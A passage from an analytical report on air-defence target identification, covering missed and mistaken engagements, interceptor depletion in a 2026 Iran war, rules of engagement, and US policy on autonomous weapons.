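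The Langley incident is good evidence of a gap in authority, but not that anyone should have fired. The drones attacked nothing, and Guillot had said a few months earlier that an "overwhelming majority" of such flights were probably the work of local hobbyists, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A shot over a populated area also endangers people on the ground, which raises the probability of hostility needed to justify firing. If the danger raises that threshold as much as scarcity did in the earlier example, it is again 25%. A commander who thinks that 5% of the drones are hostile should then hold fire even with full authority.

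Wider authority would be more useful for measures that put fewer people at risk, such as jamming. The War Zone notes that the unclear rules also covered lasers and high-power microwaves. The military has since written a standard procedure for bases to request help, but that doesn't by itself give a commander the right to act. Equipment may be the larger problem. Defense One (2025) reports that Rear Admiral Paul Spedero of the Joint Staff told Congress the military was "only marginally capable" of defending its own installations.

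### Port Shuaiba and the empty screen

The deadliest attack on American forces in the 2026 Iran war came on 1 March, a day after the war began. A jet-powered Iranian Shahed drone dived on to a command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, and killed six soldiers. Britzky's *No warning, no siren* covers the first official account, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that one projectile had made it through the air defences. His wording could suggest that someone had tried to stop the drone.

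Army investigators found that the Iranian drone that killed six US troops in Kuwait "had not been detected by radar or other defensive measures", according to ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the inquiry as saying that "None of the sensors picked it up". Survivors heard an unfamiliar sound for about ten seconds before the explosion.

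Accounts of the port's defences conflict, but nobody had a track to fire at in any case. Outlook India's *Iranian Drone Attack On US Troops In Kuwait* relays a report that investigators found several counter-drone systems in place. The Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) quotes one soldier's statement to the investigators that there was "no air defence that I was aware of".

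The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. and came out after a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38, some 20 minutes before the strike. Like Gettysburg's missing IFF replies, an empty radar screen is weaker evidence the more the equipment misses. If there is a 10% chance that a drone is on its way and the radar would detect 95% of such drones, an empty screen lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If the radar would detect only 30%, the chance is still about 7%.

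Israel's air force had relied on a similar inference in October 2024. It tracked a Hezbollah drone, lost it on radar and concluded that it had crashed into the sea. About half an hour later the drone hit a dining hall at an army base, killing four soldiers. Ynetnews' *This is how the Hezbollah UAV evaded detection, with fatal results* reports that analysts later found another minute and a half of radar track, which could have been the drone or a flock of birds.

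The public record of the 2026 war appears to contain no official finding that an American crew saw an attacker and engaged it too late. The loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait was the opposite error, firing on aircraft that should not have been engaged.

### Which of these cases looser rules could have changed

Defenders may fail to fire in time for four main reasons: they do not see the object, they see it but presume that it is friendly or harmless, they lack authority to fire, or they recognise the threat too late. Several of these can occur in one attack, so the table sorts the cases by what went wrong first.

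| Case | First cause | Could looser or more delegated rules have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Not seen | No, there was no track to fire at |
| Israeli army base, 2024 | Seen, then lost and presumed to have crashed | No, the air force had stopped looking for it |
| Tower 22, 2024 | On radar but never assessed | Hardly, since the base had nothing to shoot it down with |
| USS Stark, 1987 | Seen but presumed harmless | Only a little, because the rules already allowed fire |
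| Langley, 2023 | Seen, with no clear authority | Yes, if the drones were a threat, which nobody has established |

When nobody has seen the attacker, looser firing rules can only do harm, because they don't help detect it and they put every tracked friendly aircraft at risk of being fired on by mistake. Better sensors and thicker roofs help in these cases.

A late response usually results from an earlier failure. Stark's crew presumed for nine minutes that there was no attack, then recognised it about two minutes before the first missile hit. Delegating authority saves time only if the crew is waiting for approval, and Moncrief had not asked anyone for permission to fire.

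That leaves only the presumption of harmlessness and the lack of authority as reasons to loosen the rules, and the lack of authority is the stronger reason. A crew that believes an aircraft is harmless won't shoot at it, even if the rules allow them to. Requiring the crew to take certain steps when an aircraft reaches a set distance would probably help more. If Stark's crew had been required to warn any approaching combat aircraft and man the ship's weapons when it was 40 miles away, Moncrief's opinion of the jet would have mattered much less.

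### Why missed engagements are harder to count

A false engagement usually leaves evidence, because someone must account for the interceptor and the aircraft's owner notices the loss. To count a missed engagement, investigators have to establish that the object was a threat, that it came within reach, and that the defenders could have fired in time. An undetected attacker leaves no track, and if it also hits nothing, investigators may have no reason to look for one.

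Sometimes even the number of objects is unknown. Olay reports in *NORAD Commander* that Guillot, asked how many drones crossed the border from Mexico, said, "I don't know the actual number — I don't think anybody does". The estimate was more than 1,000 a month. At Langley, the number of missed engagements would be uncertain even with a perfect record of the flights, because a drone that passes over a base can count as one only if it is hostile rather than a hobbyist's.

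Success rates have the same problem. If defenders detect 100 attacking drones and shoot down 95, they can report a rate of 95%. If another 20 arrived undetected, the true rate was 79%. In CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, the United Arab Emirates accounts for about 66% of the drones detected in the 2026 campaign, but only 55% of the recorded strikes. The Emirates may have stopped a larger share of the drones sent against them than their neighbours did, or their sensors may have detected a larger share.

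Governments also control much of the evidence. Five months after the strike on Port Shuaiba, the military had still not released its findings, and Senator Tammy Baldwin wrote to its regional commander in August 2026 to press for them (Baldwin 2026). The version that emerged in December had more than 50 pages blanked out.

Defenders with two separate kinds of sensor can estimate how many drones both missed, by a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose that in one month a radar detects 80 drones, a network of microphones detects 60, and 48 appear in both records. The radar detected 80% of the drones that the microphones detected. If it detected the same share of all drones, there were 100. The two systems together recorded 92, so about eight got past both. The estimate is too low if the same drones tend to escape both systems, for instance by taking a route that neither covers.

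## Combat records of interceptors spent

Armed forces usually know how many interceptors they have fired because each one has to be replaced, whereas missed engagements are hard to count. They rarely publish what they fired each one at, and the number of launches alone can't distinguish three kinds of waste. A crew may fire at a harmless object, fire more interceptors at a real threat than it needed, or use an expensive interceptor where a cheap weapon would have worked. Better identification mainly prevents shots at harmless objects. The number of surplus shots depends more on how reliable the interceptors are and how much time the crew has, and crews often fire expensive interceptors at cheap threats because they have nothing cheaper to fire.

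### Patriots fired at nothing in 1991

The fullest count of shots at harmless objects comes from the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* lists 20 false targets that Patriot radars detected. Batteries fired at only some of them, launching 22 missiles according to one report and 24 according to an official. Patriot units, including those that defended Israel, fired 158 missiles during the war, so about one launch in seven was at a false target.

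Stray signals from American radar planes, jamming equipment, airport radars and radios had entered through the open back of the Patriot radar, and flawed software treated them as missiles. In the first days of the war, computers alone decided when to fire. The Army later changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the radars, and the units switched to a manual mode. The department found no shots at false targets after 23 January and presumes the technical repairs were the reason. The switch to manual firing may also have helped, but the department doesn't say when it happened.

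The false targets began on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on that theatre. One battery fired at a false target that day and received credit for the war's first successful interception of an Iraqi Scud. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Army's assessment of Patriot's performance didn't fully account for the missiles fired and left out the number of false targets.

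### Gunfire mistaken for rockets

On 25 March 2018, Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, fired at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza. The system had misidentified the bullets as rockets heading towards the Israeli community of Zikim. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports that it fired about 20 interceptors, at roughly $50,000 each. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reports 10. The interceptors destroyed themselves after finding no target, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say*.

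Brigadier General Tzvika Haimovitch, who commanded Israel's air defences, denied that people or equipment had failed. The air force had deliberately made the system more sensitive because of unrest at the border, and the crew had five seconds to decide. Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, also quotes him as saying that in quiet periods he would intercept things he would leave alone in an emergency, and that he didn't fear running out of interceptors. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the firing threshold is lower when the crew is unlikely to need the interceptor later.

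The false alarm used up interceptors, and its sirens also sent thousands of people to shelters. False alarms can lead people to ignore real ones. An Israeli tank also shelled two Hamas positions in response, although nobody had fired a rocket.

### Balloons, unknown objects and a friendly drone

In February 2023, American fighters shot down three unidentified objects over Alaska, Canada's Yukon territory and Lake Huron, days after destroying a Chinese surveillance balloon. They fired four missiles at the three objects because the first shot over Lake Huron missed. General Mark Milley said this was the only miss, according to *F-16 Missile Missed 'Object' Shot Down Over Lake Huron* (2023). Defense Daily identifies the missiles as AIM-9X Sidewinders, which cost about $447,000 each at recent prices.

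Commanders knew they hadn't identified these objects, so the shots weren't misidentifications in the usual sense. The Pentagon said it had not assessed the Lake Huron object as a "kinetic military threat", Michigan Public (2023) reported. President Joe Biden ordered the shot on the advice of military leaders, who were concerned because the object was flying at about 20,000 feet, where it might endanger airliners, and had passed near sensitive military sites. Officials thought they had detected the same object over Montana a day earlier, but the extra day hadn't given them enough information to rule out a shot.

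Two incidents in Texas in February 2026 involved lasers instead of missiles. Near El Paso, US Customs and Border Protection used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon against what it took for a Mexican cartel's drone. The target was apparently a party balloon, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). NPR's source said the laser hit the balloon, but the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that it hit nothing. Aviation officials closed the airspace over the city for several hours, and medical flights had to divert to an airport 45 miles away.

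About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock shot down a Customs and Border Protection drone. The agency hadn't told the military it was flying there, a Pentagon official told the Daily Herald. Advance notice would have let the soldiers identify the drone. Better sensors might not have helped, since the soldiers could have seen it clearly without knowing whose it was.

A laser uses no interceptors, so its crew has little need to ration shots. The main remaining reason to hold fire is the danger to other aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that in March officials tested an Army laser that automatically stops firing when it detects an aircraft's signals. It shut down even for an airliner that was miles from the test, approaching Albuquerque. This should protect aircraft that broadcast their presence, but it would not stop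 the laser from firing at an object that broadcasts nothing, such as a party balloon.

### What the 2026 Iran war used up

The Iran war used far more interceptors than all these incidents combined. The most detailed public estimates come from CSIS, a Washington research institute, and cover Patriot and THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles farther away and higher up than Patriot does. The Kyiv Independent's *War in Iran has used up half of US Patriot and THAAD* gives the institute's spring figures, and Korte gives its July figures in Stars and Stripes.

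| CSIS estimate | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Stock before the war, spring version | 2,330 | 360 |
| Fired by the April ceasefire, spring version | 1,060–1,430 | 190–290 |
| Stock before the war, July version | 2,330 | 452 |
| Remaining, July version | 759–827 | 234–278 |

CSIS's estimate of the pre-war THAAD stock rose by 92 between the two versions, probably because CSIS learned of deliveries it hadn't known about. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, the spring estimate starts with the interceptors delivered, deducts 5% for training and testing, and subtracts those fired in earlier wars. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* had counted 534 THAAD deliveries and reported that American forces fired more than 150 in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Deducting 5% from 534 and then subtracting 150 leaves 357, almost exactly the spring figure.

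The budget documents available in spring showed no further deliveries until April 2027. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* reports that the next year's documents showed earlier orders already arriving, apparently because the United States had moved ahead of foreign buyers. About 100 interceptors had been on order, and deducting 5% leaves 95. That is close to the 92 that CSIS added, which suggests the figures are connected, though CSIS doesn't say so outright.

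The revision greatly changes how serious the depletion looks. Firing 290 THAAD interceptors would use 81% of a stock of 360 but 64% of a stock of 452. If later deliveries are ignored, the July figures imply that American forces had used between 38% and 48% of the stock.

Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky (2026), in *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors*, report from an internal military inventory that nearly 80% of THAAD interceptors and roughly half of Patriot interceptors had been used. Their THAAD figure is much higher than the July estimate and their Patriot figure is lower, so neither source is consistently more pessimistic. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the inventories are classified.

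The Pentagon hasn't confirmed the CSIS numbers. According to Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock*, its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered a question about restocking by saying that the military "has everything it needs" to act when and where the president chooses. He did not dispute any particular figure in that answer. CSIS also concluded that the United States had enough missiles for this war, but it saw a danger in a later one, particularly against China.

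### How many interceptors each target took

Reliable figures for shots per target are scarce. The Arms Control Association reports that Patriot crews fired four of the newer PAC-3 interceptors at two missiles in the 2003 Iraq war. For the 2026 war, Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* estimates that defenders used about 410 interceptors on the 165 ballistic missiles that the United Arab Emirates reported in the first two days. The estimate assumes 2.5 interceptors per missile, so it isn't evidence of how many were actually fired at each one.

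By 30 March, defenders in the Gulf had used at least 2,400 interceptors against almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shahed drones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). If they fired all 2,400 at the ballistic missiles, they used about two interceptors per missile on average.

If crews fired two interceptors together at each of the 1,200 missiles, and each interceptor had a kill probability of 0.8, as in the earlier examples, the first would have been enough against 960 missiles and 40% of the interceptors would have been surplus. Without time for shoot-look-shoot, however, crews can guard against a miss only by firing the second interceptor before they see the result of the first.

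RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* mentions much larger salvos, of 10 or 11 interceptors for one missile and eight Patriots for one drone, but doesn't describe the engagements. If each interceptor had a kill probability of 0.8, ten would all miss about once in ten million attempts, so a crew would gain almost nothing from the last few. Such salvos would make sense only if the crew expected most of its interceptors to miss. They could also happen if several batteries fired at the same target without coordinating.

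Damage to radars may have increased the number of interceptors fired. FPRI's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) lists radars lost in Qatar, Bahrain and elsewhere, and argues that poorer tracking forces defenders to fire more missiles for the same chance of success. It estimates that American and Gulf crews fired 943 Patriots in four days, about 18 months of production.

### Expensive missiles and cheap drones

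By Korte's figures, a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $50,000. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Senator Roger Wicker told a hearing in March that American forces were firing Patriots at such drones. But CSIS concludes in *Last Rounds?* that American forces rarely did so, although Gulf states may have done it early in the war. Helicopters, fighters and short-range defences handled most of the drones.

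The difference matters because there were so many drones. The Emirates intercepted 2,256 of them before the April ceasefire, according to the Elrom Center at Tel Aviv University. Firing a single Patriot missile at just one in ten of those would have used about 226 missiles, more than a third of a year's production.

A crew should compare the interceptor's value with the damage the drone would do, so the price ratio of 80 to 1 doesn't by itself make a shot wasteful. The Shahed that hit Port Shuaiba killed six soldiers. CSIS likewise says that using a $1 million air-to-air missile is better than letting the drone through, but that it isn't a long-term solution.

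Defenders can reduce this waste by buying cheaper weapons and recognising drones early enough to use them. Middle East Eye reports that Ukraine at first fired Patriots at Shaheds, then turned to cheaper weapons such as the Gepard, a gun mounted on an armoured vehicle. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* describes a similar change in the Red Sea, where the US Navy learned to stop Houthi drones and missiles with less expensive weapons. A crew that identifies an incoming object as a slow drone while it is still far away can leave it to a helicopter, but a crew that identifies it late may have only an expensive missile available.

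### Firing only at what will hit something

Iron Dome saves interceptors by predicting where a rocket will land. After an unguided rocket's motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine its path. The radar measures part of that path, and a computer extends it to the ground. If the predicted landing point is in open country, the system doesn't fire.

Without air resistance, the calculation is short. A rocket at height h, climbing at speed u and moving horizontally at speed w, will land at a further distance of

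w(u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

where g is the acceleration of gravity. A rocket 1,000 m up that is climbing at 100 m/s and moving horizontally at 200 m/s will land about 5.5 km further on. Overestimating both speeds by 1% moves the predicted point by about 90 m, which is accurate enough to distinguish a town from a distant field.

Not firing at projectiles headed for open areas can save many interceptors. During fighting in July 2018, 73 projectiles from Gaza hit open areas and Iron Dome intercepted 37, according to CSIS's *IDF Deploys Additional Iron Dome Defenses* (2018). Firing one interceptor at each of those 110 would have used about three times as many as firing one at each of the 37.

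This method relies mainly on predicting where an object will land, rather than identifying whose it is. Haimovitch said after the 2018 false alarm that he "did not care" whether the object was a mortar, a rocket or machine-gun fire. This is reasonable when anything on a ballistic path is probably hostile and no friendly aircraft could follow that path. But the system must still recognise a ballistic projectile correctly, which it failed to do when it fired at bullets.

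The prediction also fails if the object can steer. A weapon that accelerates sideways at 1 g for its last ten seconds lands about 490 m from the predicted point, which could put it in a housing estate instead of a field. FPRI notes that Iran has fired manoeuvring warheads that change course after launch. Drones and cruise missiles can turn at any time.

Cluster warheads cause a different problem because they scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The defender cannot judge the danger from a single impact point, since a warhead heading for open ground may still drop bombs on a nearby town. The defender also has to intercept the warhead before it opens or face many small targets at once.

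The method is close to useless for aircraft. An airliner descending towards a city is on a path that ends at something protected, as was the Tornado returning to its base in 2003. The pilot decides where the aircraft goes next, and the defender can't calculate that decision from speed and height.

### Signs of rationing

A defender running short of interceptors can protect fewer places or let the less dangerous weapons through. Israel appears to have let some through. JINSA, an American research institute focused on Israel's security, reported signs that Israel had chosen not to intercept some cluster-munition threats to save its more advanced interceptors, according to Fox News. Israeli officials hadn't published their stock levels. Leaving rockets to fall on open ground is weaker evidence of a shortage, because Iron Dome does that even when interceptors are plentiful.

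Evidence of shortage in the Gulf states is clearer than evidence of rationing. JINSA estimated that Bahrain might have used 87% of its Patriot interceptors, the Emirates and Kuwait about 75%, and Qatar 40%. These figures depend on assumptions about stocks and use. Early in the war, Qatar and the Emirates denied being short, according to The New Arab's *Qatar and UAE deny they are short of interceptors* (2026). Cohen and colleagues report that by August, officials from several Gulf countries had acknowledged that low stocks could hinder their defence.

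None of this shows that a Gulf crew deliberately let a missile pass. The Emirates reported that 13 of the 186 ballistic missiles it had detected by 3 March fell into the sea (Reuters, 2026). Crews may have held fire because they predicted a harmless impact, or they may have fired and missed, and the published totals don't distinguish between the two.

CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* warned in July that low stocks might force defenders to "take more risks with interceptions". Scarcity raises the threshold for firing, so a crew rationing interceptors needs better identification than a crew with full launchers. But the radar losses that caused interceptors to be used up faster also made identification harder.

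### How much was misidentification?

Misidentification probably explains little of the interceptor depletion in 2026, but the public data can't prove it. There appears to be no public count of Patriot or THAAD interceptors fired at false targets during the war. The three F-15Es shot down over Kuwait would account for only a few missiles, and those probably came from a fighter.

Real attacks alone could explain the totals, since two interceptors for each of the Gulf's 1,200 ballistic missiles would account for all 2,400. But if crews averaged 1.8 per missile, the other 240 interceptors would have been fired at something else, such as drones, false targets or aircraft. A small error in the assumed number of shots per missile could therefore hide many mistaken launches.

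At the 1991 rate of one in seven, about 215 of the roughly 1,500 Patriots that CSIS's July figures imply would have gone to false targets. There is no particular reason to expect the same rate, since it came largely from a fault that the Army repaired, but the published figures don't rule it out.

CSIS estimated Patriot and THAAD use partly from Gulf reports of attacks and from how forces had used these weapons in the past. Because its totals include assumptions about normal firing, outsiders can't use them to tell how far crews departed from it. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* adds that it isn't clear whether Gulf states included American interceptions in their own counts. Dividing one country's launches by another's targets could make crews look wasteful or unusually efficient. To measure misidentification, investigators would need records showing, for each launch,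 how the track was labeled when the crew fired, how many interceptors were used, and what the object turned out to be.

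## What doctrine and law require before firing

Whether a crew was right to fire depends partly on its rules, which most armed forces keep secret. The United States publishes enough to reconstruct the general scheme. The Joint Chiefs replaced their 2017 air defence manual in April 2023, apparently without much change to its treatment of identification. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes that the new definition of combat identification replaces "attaining" with "achieving". But ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a manual shared by all the American services, has appendices on a classified network. Orders for a particular operation, which may specify how close an unidentified aircraft can come, are usually secret too.

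### Who names the target and who permits the shot

American doctrine divides the decision to fire into identification, commitment and engagement. An early edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual describes this sequence at length. Commitment means getting a weapon ready or moving it into position.

Commanders can delegate the authority for each step to a different level, and the choice affects which mistakes are likely. Suppose a regional control centre labels tracks and each battery may fire at any track the centre has labelled hostile. A faulty radar at one battery is then less likely to cause a mistaken shootdown, because the centre can compare that radar's data with data from other radars. But if communications fail, the battery stops receiving labels.

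If the battery's crew classifies tracks and the centre approves each shot, the centre's officers may know only what the crew reports, as happened with the USS Vincennes and its headquarters in 1988.

### Firing because of what an aircraft does

A crew doesn't always need to know who an aircraft belongs to before firing on it. The Joint Chiefs' standing rules of engagement, whose unclassified part dates from 2005, give American forces two separate grounds for firing.

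A crew may fire at an aircraft because of its status or its conduct. Once a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, the crew may fire at any aircraft it has identified as part of that force, even one that is flying away. A crew may also fire in self-defence at an aircraft that commits a hostile act, meaning an attack, or shows hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent attack. "Imminent" doesn't have to mean immediate. If there is time, the crew should warn the aircraft first and give it a chance to turn away.

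A hostile act is fairly easy to recognise, but by the time one occurs a missile may be on its way. Firing on hostile intent allows an earlier shot on much weaker evidence. For an operator watching a radar screen, the signs of intent include a direct approach, a descent, a radar lock and silence after a warning. If the warning goes out on a frequency that airliners can't receive, silence does almost nothing to distinguish an attacker from an airliner (a likelihood ratio of about 1), because neither would answer.

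The U.S. Air Force treats self-defence as part of every set of engagement rules and every weapons control status, but says this right may not extend to defending others, depending on the instructions for the operation. A battery under weapons hold could therefore fire at a missile coming towards it but might need an order to fire at one heading for a nearby port.

A wrong classification also matters more when a crew can fire in self-defence. Because the Tornado shot down in 2003 was labelled an anti-radiation missile, it appeared to be committing a hostile act, and the Patriot crew had both permission to fire and a reason to hurry.

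### The rules after Stark and after Vincennes

The rules already allowed USS Stark to defend itself in May 1987. The revision that followed put more weight on a captain's duty to act against hostile intent before the ship was hit. Later that year, the United States issued a public notice telling pilots in the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies and warning that an aircraft might be at risk if it didn't answer a warship or behaved threateningly. The notice made a pilot's silence more suspicious, but only if the pilot had read it and could hear the warship's call.

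After Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 in July 1988, most of the remedies made public were meant to improve the information crews had. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, called for warships to coordinate more closely with civil air traffic controllers and to have radios that could receive civil frequencies. The 2005 rules still include the right to fire on hostile intent. The orders for the Gulf may have become stricter, but they are classified.

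On the public record, the 1987 revision lowered the level of certainty at which the Navy expected a captain to fire, and the 1988 remedies mainly gave captains better evidence rather than restoring the earlier threshold.

### When location stands in for identity

Zones apply the idea behind safe corridors to whole blocks of airspace. In a weapons engagement zone, the crews of one kind of weapon are normally responsible for engaging threats. Missile crews have that responsibility in a missile engagement zone, and fighter crews have it in a fighter engagement zone. In a joint engagement zone, both operate at once and have to tell friend from enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later widened these definitions to cover ballistic missiles.

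A weapons-free zone gives a crew the most freedom to fire, because it shifts the burden of identification from the crew to the pilot, who has to prove that the aircraft is friendly. The American definition limits these zones to important sites other than air bases, which makes sense because friendly aircraft, some of them damaged, have to return to their bases.

The probability that an off-route track is hostile depends on the share of all tracks that are hostile. Suppose 2% of friendly flights leave their assigned routes and 80% of attackers fly outside them. An attacker is then 40 times as likely as a friendly flight to be off route. If half of all tracks are hostile, an off-route track is almost 98% likely to be hostile. If only 1% of all tracks are hostile, that probability falls to about 29%, far below the 80% needed in the earlier example to justify firing at a possible friendly aircraft.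 A zone drawn up for a heavy raid may therefore endanger friendly aircraft when few tracks are hostile.

Losing contact with headquarters creates a similar problem, because a cut-off American unit continues under its last orders, which may be out of date. If headquarters set weapons free for an expected raid and then changed the status to tight, a battery that missed the message would still be under weapons free. A commander can reduce this risk by putting an expiry time on the order, after which a cut-off unit returns to weapons tight for aircraft but stays free to engage ballistic missiles. Iran's rule in 2020 avoided stale orders by giving a cut-off operator no authority to fire.

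### Automatic fire by type of target

American doctrine gives crews the most freedom to fire at ballistic missiles because a ballistic missile can't be a friendly aircraft. For the same reason, these are the easiest targets to leave to a machine. But automatic fire requires extremely accurate classification when friendly traffic is heavy. In the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. At those rates, keeping friendly aircraft to at most one in 100 automatic launches would require software that mislabels no more than about one friendly flight in 450,000 as a missile. A test with a few hundred flights can't show that a system is that reliable.

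On an Aegis cruiser or destroyer, officers set the rules for automatic fire in advance. They enter conditions, known as doctrine statements, that tell the computer what to do with tracks of a given identity, height, speed, distance and course. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the settings range from manual control to "Auto-Special", in which the ship fires at any track that meets the conditions. The captain decides when to activate a statement, and the crew can block all launches with a switch.

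A captain might allow automatic fire at unidentified tracks that are within 15 nautical miles, below 200 feet, faster than 450 knots and heading for the ship. The sea-skimming missile in the earlier example, which flies at about 580 knots, would meet these conditions. An airliner climbing through 12,000 feet would not, nor would a helicopter. But the rule would also exclude a 100-knot attack drone, and lowering the minimum speed to include the drone would also include low-flying helicopters. The officer who writes the rule may have hours to think about it, but must write it without seeing the aircraft it will apply to.

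### Drones in peacetime airspace

European governments have had to write rules for drones that cross their borders in peacetime. After drones entered Lithuania from Belarus, its parliament changed the law in September 2025 to let the army shoot down any drone that violates Lithuanian airspace. Previously, the army had needed more evidence of a threat. Now it can fire based on location alone, before the drone's owner and purpose are known. Because nobody is on board, the loss from a mistaken shot, F, is mostly the danger from falling debris and the interceptor itself.

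Under German law, whether the state may shoot down an aircraft depends on who is on board. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, because killing innocent passengers to save others violated their dignity. The court said this objection did not apply to an aircraft carrying no one or only attackers. In line with that distinction, a bill the German cabinet approved in November 2025 would allow the armed forces to use weapons against drones in support of the police. Both countries' approaches depend on the crew correctly identifying the object as a drone, which is hard at night when it is the size of a light aircraft.

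The United States has so far changed its procedures more than its firing rules. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memorandum Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Anyone who refuses a request must give signed reasons. The existing rules on operational use still apply, according to the official announcement, which the St. Kitts Nevis Observer carries as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memorandum should get equipment to bases sooner, but it doesn't help a commander who already has the equipment decide whether a particular drone belongs to a hobbyist.

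### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, governs how the American military approves such weapons. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts a system from this review if it meets all of these conditions:

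- an operator supervises it and can stop it
- it selects materiel, not people, as its targets
- it provides local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks
- it protects a base with people in it or a vehicle or ship with people on board

A separate exemption covers supervised systems that protect deployed drones and uncrewed ships. The directive would sort some typical arrangements as follows:

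| Arrangement | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Software identifies a track and an operator selects it for engagement | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A supervised ship's gun fires at any incoming missile that meets preset conditions | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| An unsupervised jammer disrupts drones without damaging them physically | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |
| An interceptor drone finds and rams drones over a battlefield with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

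The exemption in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered only static defence of staffed bases and onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version added networked defence, in which the weapon may be far from the base it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Even so, "local defense" and "installations" seem a poor fit for space-based interceptors that protect a whole country. If Golden Dome's boost-phase weapons had to fire without waiting for an operator, they would probably need the senior review.

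Exempt systems still need realistic testing, legal review, trained operators and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this phrase doesn't require a human in the loop. A person can exercise that judgement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to switch the system on. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American government said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the situation.

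The directive also defines an operator-supervised system as one that people can stop before it does unacceptable damage. If the target may be an airliner, a single hit is unacceptable, so the operator must stop the engagement before the interceptor arrives. In the sea-skimming example, an interceptor fired 10 seconds after detection flies for about 20 seconds, while one fired at 60 seconds flies for eight. If the crew can destroy its own interceptor in flight, an early shot leaves more time to correct a mistake than a late one.

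### Where the directive draws its line

Patriot's history shows a weakness in the categories. The senior review depends on whether a person or a machine selects the target, but a semi-autonomous weapon may use software to identify it. A system whose software labelled a friendly jet as a missile would still count as semi-autonomous if an operator chose to fire at that track, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did.

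Raids also make it hard to tell which targets an operator has approved. An operator of a semi-autonomous system may approve a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of targets. Just Security gives the example of a tank formation that scatters after an operator has approved an attack on it, leaving it unclear whether drones may hunt the individual tanks. In air defence, an operator might approve fire at 30 incoming drones, and then a few more tracks might join them. If the system also engaged the new tracks, one of which could be a friendly helicopter, it would be choosing targets that no person had selected.

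The directive covers friendly fire under "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't mean to target. Designers must reduce the probability of such engagements to an acceptable level, but the directive specifies that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing. It gives no number for the acceptable level, so two programmes could comply with it and accept very different rates of friendly fire.

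A revision is overdue. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews, but no new text appears to have been published by early December. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire, including by semi-autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, hoping that a host country would then restrict American bases or overflights.

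American targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a passage on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" from a manual approved in April 2026. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx can do both in its automatic mode, so the statement can be true only if Phalanx's older, rule-based software doesn't count as AI.

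### What the law requires when a crew is in doubt

The law of armed conflict applies to defensive fire too. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence "in offence or in defence". Before attacking, forces must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If they learn that it isn't, they must cancel or suspend the attack. When in doubt, they must treat an object normally used for civilian purposes as civilian.

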